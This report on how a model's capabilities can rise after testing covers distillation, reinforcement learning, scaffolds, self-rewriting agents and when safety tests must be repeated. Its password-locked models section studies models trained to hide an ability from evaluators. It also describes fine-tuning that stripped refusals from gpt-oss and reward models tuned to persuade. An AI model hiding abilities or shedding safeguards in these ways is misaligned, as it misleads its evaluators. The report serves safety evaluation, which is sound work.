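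Reinforcement learning usually takes more compute than supervised fine-tuning because the model generates all the answers it learns from. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used eight answers to each of 128 problems per training step, or 1,024 answers of up to 8,192 tokens each. That is about as many answers in one step as in the whole training set of s1, a well-known experiment in low-compute supervised fine-tuning.

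### A thousand worked solutions

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to build a strong reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in maths and science, and had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models write out its reasoning and answer for each. They then removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two ordinary models could solve. They selected 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 questions, drawing from 50 subject areas and favouring questions with long reasoning.

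Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on these examples. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, so the run used no more than about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Pre-training a model of this size on one trillion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the researchers describe pre-training as using trillions of tokens. The fine-tuning therefore used less than 0.02% as much compute as the pre-training.

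They also tried budget forcing. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the ending and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tests: AIME 2024 (a maths competition for school students), MATH500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
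|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before fine-tuning | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Same model, 1,000 examples chosen at random | 1,000 | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| Same model, all the examples | 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
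| OpenAI's o1-preview | Not public | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

The AIME column shows the largest gain in percentage points but is the least reliable, because the test has only 30 problems. Fine-tuning added seven correct answers and budget forcing two more. Muennighoff and colleagues also used this test to compare ways of lengthening the reasoning, so the 56.7% partly reflects picking the best result. The MATH500 gain of 43 correct answers out of 500 is more reliable. On GPQA Diamond, which depends more on scientific knowledge, s1 stayed well below o1-preview.

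Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours and did not produce a clearly better model than s1, which was trained on a thousand. On AIME, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. DeepSeek's model, trained on 800 times as many examples as s1, did score considerably higher on AIME, so distillation with more than a thousand examples can improve a model further.

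Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the ability to reason was already in the model from pre-training and that fine-tuning "just activates it". They offer this as a hypothesis, which the experiment did not test, but one detail of their data supports it. Their grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, so the model improved by imitating reasoning that often reached the wrong answer. It was probably learning a way of working more than facts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and treats the same result as revealing that reasoning is latent in pre-trained weights. But the examples came from a stronger model, and the scores don't rule out that they also taught some new methods.

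Muennighoff and colleagues gave the original model more inference compute by running it up to 64 times per question and taking the most common answer, but it still performed worse than s1. An evaluator who had tried only this method would have underestimated how much the model could improve with about $20 of training (assuming chips rent for about $3 an hour).

### Models trained to hide an ability

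Testing whether fine-tuning finds hidden abilities requires a model whose hidden abilities are already known. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, training each one to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers then tried to recover the full performance without using the password.

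The main experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice questions. On the three tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information.

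Fine-tuning on one branch of maths also restored performance in the others, usually even when each branch had its own password. Evaluators may therefore be able to bring out an ability without demonstrations of every dangerous task. However, demonstrations from a field in which the model's ability had never been hidden did little to restore performance in fields where it had, so fine-tuning on harmless work might fail to reveal an ability that is hidden only on dangerous tasks.

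Poor demonstrations were a more serious obstacle. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, it surpassed Llama 7B but often stayed well below its real ability, however many examples it saw. They point out that this weakens an evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The problem would be worst for a model that surpasses the people who write its demonstrations.

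Reinforcement learning does not need good demonstrations, but its success depends on how well the model performs at the start. Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model generate 640 answers in each round and trained it on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden performance at writing code and explaining faults. It worked much less well in maths, because the locked model was imitating a very weak model and so almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

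These models may be easier to unlock than naturally occurring cases because Greenblatt and colleagues specifically trained the strong behaviour into them. In a small artificial task, models that learned to hide the ability from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned to hide it in fine-tuning. The experiments also cover only abilities that the right prompt could have brought out. They show that fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting misses, but failed fine-tuning doesn't prove that an ability is absent, especially when the demonstrations are weak or the model never succeeds by chance.

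### An effect measured on people

Most of this evidence consists of scores on problems with known answers. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured persuasion, which has no answer key. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, most of whom talked with one of 19 language models that tried to change their mind on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion afterwards between those who talked with a model and a control group.

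The researchers tried two kinds of training on small and large versions of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. In one, they fine-tuned the model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This added 0.26 points to the effect, which was not statistically significant. In the other, they used 56,283 conversations to train a separate reward model that predicted how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. The Llama model then wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.32 points.

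The reward model raised the persuasive effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Among models given the same conversational training, each tenfold increase in pre-training compute added 1.83 points. At that rate, gaining 2.32 points would take nearly 20 times as much pre-training compute.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that actors with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems this way. However, the method also relied on a large model. The small Llama model produced many answers, and a reward model chose among them. Llama's weights did not change in this condition, but the researchers made the reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service. OpenAI could cut off access to the large model, although someone might train an open-weight model to replace it.

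The reward model helped much less with the leading commercial models. It made no detectable difference to them in the second experiment and added 0.8 points in the third. The researchers suggest that these models give more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose from. A plain instruction to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic prompt, with no training.

Ordinary updates by a developer can have a larger effect than either. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to differ only in post-training. The share of its factual claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. A measurement of the older version's persuasiveness would therefore have been out of date for the newer one, even though both were called GPT-4o.

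These effects come from paid volunteers who talked to the model for nine minutes on average. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained a month later, so the volunteers were not just being polite in the moment. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it is much less clear whether people would choose to have such conversations outside a study.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open-weight model

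Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous outsiders could make them (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers considered an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

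OpenAI researchers used the company's own reinforcement learning methods to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. The version they tested no longer refused dangerous requests. They compared it with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below "High", the level at which its policy calls for stronger safeguards.

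In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and below it on the other three. On a set of outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

In cybersecurity, training on 264 exercises slightly raised the score on professional-level exercises, but chance could explain the gain. The model scored below o3 on every test, and neither model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, repeated sampling inside the scaffold and other methods, none of which added more than four points. They estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set.

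The difference between the two fields fits the rest of the evidence. In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from better use of the browser. On one long-answer test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its ability. The fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. In cybersecurity, the original model did not refuse, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work with tools. Its remaining failures were mostly general, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon, and a few hundred exercises did not fix them.

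Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open-weight models but did not substantially advance the frontier. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

This is a much stronger test than running the released model as it is. It covers a large part of *E*(*t*), the set-ups that people can reach, and OpenAI's researchers are probably better at reinforcement learning than most attackers. But it still gives only a lower bound on the model's capabilities. Wallace and colleagues say that larger datasets, more elaborate scaffolds or additional pre-training might have brought out more. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison may overstate how advanced gpt-oss is relative to them.

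The conclusion could also become outdated, because the weights stay available while outsiders gain better methods and stronger models to distil from. Part of the case for release was that other open-weight models were nearly as capable. By that reasoning, a series of releases could each look safe while together increasing the overall danger. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

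### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The small gain in cybersecurity raises the more general question of whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable at solving problems it could already solve sometimes. If it only improves reliability, an evaluator could learn a great deal about a model's future abilities by sampling it many times before further training.

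Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing models' pass@k scores before and after reinforcement learning, for many values of *k*. They covered maths, programming and visual reasoning, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models scored higher with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after it.

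Training can raise a model's average score on a single attempt while lowering its pass@64, an effect researchers call sharpening. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 10% of attempts. After training, it solves one on 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average on a single attempt has risen from 10% to 45%, while its pass@64 has fallen from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found further signs of it. The original model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model could, and it assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions. They conclude that current reinforcement learning does not produce fundamentally new reasoning. Distillation did better in their comparison, where a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions outperformed its original version at every number of attempts.

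Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reply that pass@k gives too much credit for luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting it right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as correct only if the answer was right and a second language model judged the reasoning to be right too. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning beat its original version at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

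They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let *α* be the chance that correct reasoning leads to a right answer, *β* the chance that faulty reasoning does, and *p* the share of attempts with correct reasoning. The average reward is *pα* + (1 − *p*)*β*, so correct reasoning earns more than the average by

(1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*).

This is positive whenever *α* is larger than *β*, and training therefore shifts the model towards correct reasoning.

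The reply weakens the evidence from maths but doesn't settle the dispute. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read some of the solutions. The original model had solved 25 very hard problems from a set of school maths questions, and 24 of these had at least one solution with valid reasoning. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass all the tests. The argument about *α* and *β* shows that correct reasoning becomes more common, but not that the trained model discovers reasoning the original could never have produced.

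A controlled experiment suggests that both sides may be right about different tasks. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score but not pass@128. On longer problems, it also raised pass@128, by up to 42%, provided that the training problems were slightly harder than those in pre-training. Training on much harder problems did not reliably help. Reinforcement learning also failed to carry a skill over to another kind of story problem if that kind had made up 0.1% of pre-training or less, but succeeded when it had made up 1%.

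These models had only 100 million parameters and did only arithmetic, so the exact thresholds will not carry over to large models. The explanation is still plausible, because standard maths tests resemble much of a large model's pre-training data, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to add except reliability.

Results from 2026 are also mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found sharpening in a 14-billion-parameter model, whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell by 3.4. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model could solve all of them within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its single attempts succeeded. In another experiment, however, a further 2,000 steps of training produced a modest gain that the paper attributes to better reasoning. *RL Excursions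 during Pre-Training* (2026) found sharpening when reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning on the same questions. Without the fine-tuning, reinforcement learning improved both pass@1 and pass@32.

Agents that work with tools may gain more. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search through documents, and the trained version did better with two attempts than the original did with sixteen. *KARL* presents this as evidence of new capability. But sixteen attempts are too few to settle the question, since the original models in Yue and colleagues' study often needed tens or hundreds to catch up. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, still describes the question as open.

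The distinction matters less for safety than the dispute might suggest, because training that only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do can take it from almost never finishing a task to usually finishing it. Many dangerous tasks require a long series of steps, and the model has to get each one right. If a task has 20 independent steps and the model cannot go back to fix mistakes, raising its success rate per step from 80% to 99% raises its chance of completing the task from about 1% to about 82%.

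If sharpening explains most of the gains, evaluators can use pass@k at a large *k* to roughly forecast how well a model could perform on one attempt after more training. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, the trained models' single-attempt scores were still more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256, which suggests that better training methods could raise those scores much further. The forecast would miss whatever distillation or reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks adds, so it is not an upper bound.

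### Expensive for developers, cheap for outsiders

Developers' own post-training is no longer always cheap, judging by Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-R1. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, that model's reinforcement learning used millions of samples over several stages, while s1 used 1,000 examples. Wen and colleagues note that the cost of reinforcement learning has kept most academic studies to models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. The evidence in the dispute over sharpening therefore comes largely from training runs much smaller than those of the big developers.

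Reinforcement learning takes especially large amounts of compute when tasks are long. In pre-training, a model learns something from every token, but with a simple pass-or-fail reward it gets only one result per attempt. If each attempt at a software task takes 2 million tokens, eight attempts use 16 million tokens and produce eight results. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from them.

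Outsiders can avoid much of this cost if they have access to the trained model's reasoning, because they can train another model on it. Google paid to train the Gemini model that wrote the solutions for s1, and Muennighoff and colleagues needed only about 7 chip-hours to transfer part of its ability to a different model. A developer can make this harder by withholding the reasoning, but not for an open-weight model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the later s1.1 models used reasoning from the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini's.

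Training a model to copy another model's solutions doesn't always help. When Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful cybersecurity solutions from a forerunner of o3, its scores did not improve. Gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning, whereas the starting model for s1 had no comparable training in long reasoning. Cheap fine-tuning seems to add most when a model's developer has skipped an obvious kind of training.

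An evaluator also has to decide how much money to assume an outsider will spend. At $3 per chip-hour, the training run for s1 cost about $21, and a million dollars would buy almost 50,000 times as much computation. The smaller budget is enough to copy a published training method, while the larger one is enough to run reinforcement learning on tasks the outsider chooses. A model that shows no dangerous ability after training with the published method may still show one after reinforcement learning.

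## Gains found after a model was released

People who work with existing models often get far better results than the published scores. Like case reports in medicine, their accounts describe individual cases without a control group. The gains can be large, but people usually change several things at once and rarely publish failed attempts.

### Two settings on a game benchmark

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general reasoning. The player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it needs compared with people.

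GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in ARC Prize's scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of that scaffold. The scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used context compaction instead of deleting old messages, the model scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, and it reports only the combined effect of the two changes. But both settings are standard in its products, and any paying customer can turn them on.

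ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses on the day it launched in September 2026, using games that ARC Prize keeps private. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction for long sessions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

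| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

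The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. Extra computation cannot explain the gap, since the adapter cost less at every level. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, notes that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points.

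ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because every company's models get the same minimal interface. The adapter score shows how well a model performs with the memory features its own developer designed. Mixing the two scores exaggerates progress between models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the 99.9% adapter score. TNW reports that news coverage, including its own, widely compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which is a Standard score. About 37 of the 92 points between those figures come from the change of harness.

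An evaluator has good reason to use the Standard harness when comparing companies' models, but she needs the adapter score to find out what users can do with Astra.

### One researcher and three companies' models

ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC Prize test, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few solved examples, infers the rule and gets two guesses at a new grid. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a system he built over several months as an independent researcher. It collects up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle: 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. The models work out some answers from text and some from a picture of the grids, and write programs to produce others. The system then calls GPT-5.2 three more times to read all the reasoning and choose the final two guesses.

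In ARC Prize's test on its hidden puzzles, Land's system scored 72.9% at a cost of $38.99 per puzzle. On its own, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% at the same reasoning setting for $1.90 per puzzle, and Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% for $2.40. Land's system therefore scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 and cost about 20 times as much. Land also compares his result with 54.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, but that score came from another enhanced system, built by a company called Poetiq, rather than from Gemini alone.

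Most of the gain probably came from making many varied attempts. At least one candidate answer was right for 144 of the 167 test grids in the public puzzles, and the system solved 128. Choosing the most common answers would have solved about 120. The judges recovered seven more by reading the reasoning, and one by combining parts of several wrong answers.

Land tuned the system on these public puzzles, where it scored 76.1%. The small drop to 72.9% on the hidden ones suggests that he had not fitted it closely to the puzzles he had seen. Part of the drop came from problems with the official run, which could not use tools with OpenAI's models and had many connection failures. Land expects the advantage to be temporary, and says that newer single models have already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost. For a time, though, one person's system beat every model and every other entry on ARC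 Prize's verified leaderboard.

### A research assistant and its base model

*AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google system built mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A coordinating agent divides a problem into parallel lines of work. Other agents write code, search the literature and draft proofs, and reviewer agents send work back when they find errors. Google designed the system to work with a mathematician, but it ran alone in benchmark tests.

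The system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%) on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. Gemini 3.1 Pro by itself had solved nine (19%). Epoch AI ran the test and entered the problems itself, and Google's developers never saw them.

The 29-point gap comes from tests run under different conditions. Epoch AI had tested the base model in its standard scaffold, which has a token limit, while the co-mathematician had no such limit and up to 48 hours per problem. The co-mathematician could also call Gemini Deep Think, a separate reasoning system, so some of the gain may come from a stronger solver rather than from the organisation around the base model. *AI co-mathematician* acknowledges that the system probably cost more to run than earlier entrants but gives no price.

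More attempts alone would have closed a little of the gap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that another model, GPT-5 Pro, solved six problems in each of two runs but eight different problems across both, so a single repeat raised its score by 4 percentage points.

Epoch AI also found errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems across all four tiers, in a review cited by *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026). Epoch AI released the corrected Tier 4 set in June 2026, after Google published its result. A lead of 14 problems would probably remain after the corrections, but its size could change.

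### Unsolved problems, with the failures counted

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems that nobody has solved. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, chose 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty, all open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean, a programming language for proofs that software can check. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none.

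The same version of Astra solved five conjectures across all of Epoch AI's attempts, which included larger budgets, different agent set-ups and repeated tries. Its score was two partly because Epoch AI set a cost limit of $300. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software charged it at about half the true rate, and failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572. Astra solved a third conjecture in that run for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it for exceeding the limit. A budget not quite twice as large would therefore have raised the score from two to three. Astra solved each of the remaining two in only one of three attempts, for $363 and $617.

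Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that the figure of five is not a benchmark score, because budgets, set-ups and numbers of attempts varied. Astra succeeded in all ten attempts it made at the two conjectures in the official score.

These attempts are unusually informative because Epoch AI also reports the failures. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures and solved none of them. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, or about $330 each, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000. Counting only the successes would therefore greatly understate the cost of finding a solution.

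By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. That count includes solutions from any source, many of them from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs, so it does not measure how much more capability people could have got out of Astra.

In a smaller case, two outsiders, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open problem from a different set, one that no AI system was known to have solved. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could then solve it at least some of the time in Epoch AI's own scaffold. Models from three companies had this ability, and it was discovered because Barreto and Price tried the problem with GPT-5.4 Pro.

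### Models that rewrite their own scaffolds

People designed the set-ups in all these cases, but a model can do some of that work too. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent, consisting of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a command line and a file editor. Their software keeps an archive of agents and repeats four steps:

1. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
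2. The agent studies the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. The agent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The software tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

The model's weights stay the same throughout. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. A separate search on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were mostly ordinary engineering, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best.

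The 30-point gain looks more impressive because the starting agent was weak. Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold had already reached about 33% on the same benchmark with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over a third of the gain was therefore needed just to match a basic scaffold, though the two teams may have used different samples of tasks.

Choosing the best of many agents also inflates that agent's score. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the best agent scored 38.0%, over 7 points higher than on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench score is not corrected for this inflation, because it comes from tasks that helped select the agent.

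Some of the improvements transferred to another benchmark and a newer model. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the scaffold evolved on SWE-bench, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% in the original scaffold. The 19.0% score was slightly below the older model's, which suggests that the original scaffold suited the new model badly.

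*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several later systems of this kind, including Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest measured gains from 2026. In that study, models rewrote their own scaffolds while playing the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5%, compared with 43.3% when it could revise its play but not its scaffold. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2% when it could revise its scaffold and 21.1% when it could not. Both setups had a limit of 2,000 actions.

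Changing only Opus's stored notes raised its score to 59.3%. The rest of the gain came from additions such as a tool that compares successive screens. Each scaffold was fitted to a single game, so the experiment does not show that the models found a better scaffold for games in general.

Wang and colleagues looked for a scaffold that would help with new tasks but found no average gain. They ran an automated search on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, used ten more to choose the best scaffold, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after. With so few tasks, the test could have missed a gain of a few points.

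Repeated attempts in the original scaffold also solved more tasks than automated scaffold revision did when the search and the scoring used the same tasks. Five plain attempts solved 82.0% of tasks, while five scaffold revisions solved an average of 79.0%, counting a task as solved if any revision solved it. The automated method came from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), which had run its search on all 89 tasks of an earlier Terminal-Bench version but also checked the result on SWE-bench Verified.

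Wang and colleagues suggest that a command line and a short prompt are already enough for most Terminal-Bench tasks that current models can solve. The games, by contrast, are unfamiliar, leave more room for improvement and give constant feedback. Automated search may therefore help most where a model's first score is poor and it is easy to check whether a change has worked.

One model can improve the scaffold that another model runs in. *Object-Oriented Harness* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.8 to rewrite the code around Gemini 3.5 Flash, then freezes that code before testing it on new tasks. Similarly, a model released next year could write better scaffolds for a model released today. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that a frozen model sets an eventual ceiling but does not guarantee steady behaviour before that ceiling is reached. This is a hypothesis, and the paper's coding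 data show only that gains shrink with each further round of revision.

### What one success can establish

A single verified success raises the lower bound on what the model can do, no matter how many other attempts failed.

Estimating how often attempts at such gains succeed, and what the gains cost, requires data on the failures too. Adamczewski and Bloom repeat a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao about AI results in his field: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

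Selective reporting can even produce a gain where none exists. Suppose 20 teams each build a scaffold that makes no difference, and test it on 50 tasks with a model that solves half of them on average. By luck alone, the best team will typically score about 63%. If only that team publishes, readers see a 13-point gain. Testing the winning scaffold on new tasks would remove most of this error, and ARC Prize did this for Land's system by using hidden puzzles.

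Leaked tasks could also exaggerate the gain. A leak would raise the unenhanced score too, but it could raise the enhanced score more, since a model that has partly memorized an answer is more likely to produce it in 29 attempts than in one. Epoch AI says that OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. This does not affect Google's result, but it complicates any similar claim about an OpenAI model. The Erdős conjectures had no known solutions to leak when Epoch AI ran its tests, but later models may train on the solutions published since.

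The cases also differ in who found the gain, what it cost and when.

| Case | Gain in points | Who made the change | Reported cost | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 | 25 | OpenAI | A sixth of the output tokens | After release, by July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 37 | ARC Prize, with OpenAI's memory features | $18,817, compared with $26,098 | Launch day |
| Land's system on ARC-AGI-2 | 20 | An independent researcher | $38.99 per puzzle, compared with $1.90 | Within weeks of release |
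| AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 29 | Google | No token limit, up to 48 hours per problem | Within months of release |
| GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős conjectures | 4 | Epoch AI | Over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 | Before release |
| Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Verified | 30 | University researchers and the company Sakana AI | About two weeks of running | About seven months after release |
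| Claude Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3 | 34 | Researchers led from the Allen Institute for AI | The same 2,000 actions per game | Within months of release |

Both Astra gains were available by launch day, and OpenAI already used the two settings that helped GPT-5.6 Sol, so better elicitation before release could have found these gains. Land's system was harder for any one developer to anticipate because it combined models from three competing companies. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that outsiders can find large improvements months after a model's release, at least when they start from a weak scaffold.

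None of these cases measures a capability that safety thresholds usually cover, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest, since some developers also set thresholds for automating AI research, but its scores come from ordinary programming tasks. The evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from planned tests, such as AISI's cyber experiments and OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss.

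Some of the same methods would probably help with dangerous tasks, because keeping a model's reasoning and making several attempts are not specific to games or mathematics. The gains may not be as large, because most of these systems had quick feedback from a game, a proof checker or software tests. Cyber tasks can often provide similar feedback, but feedback from laboratory work in biology is slower and less certain.

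## What company policies and laws say about testing a model again

Many of the gains described so far left the model's weights unchanged. Whether a developer must repeat safety tests after such a gain depends on the re-evaluation triggers in company policies and laws. These triggers are dates, changes or observations that require the developer to test a model again.

The rules are easier to compare using a hypothetical case in which nobody retrains the model. A developer tests a model in January, finds it well below a capability threshold and releases it. In March an outside researcher publishes a scaffold that doubles the model's score on the dangerous tasks. In April the developer raises the token budget in its own product tenfold.

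### Anthropic's schedule from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is roughly the compute that training would have taken without any improvement in methods, so it rises when methods improve as well as when training runs get bigger.

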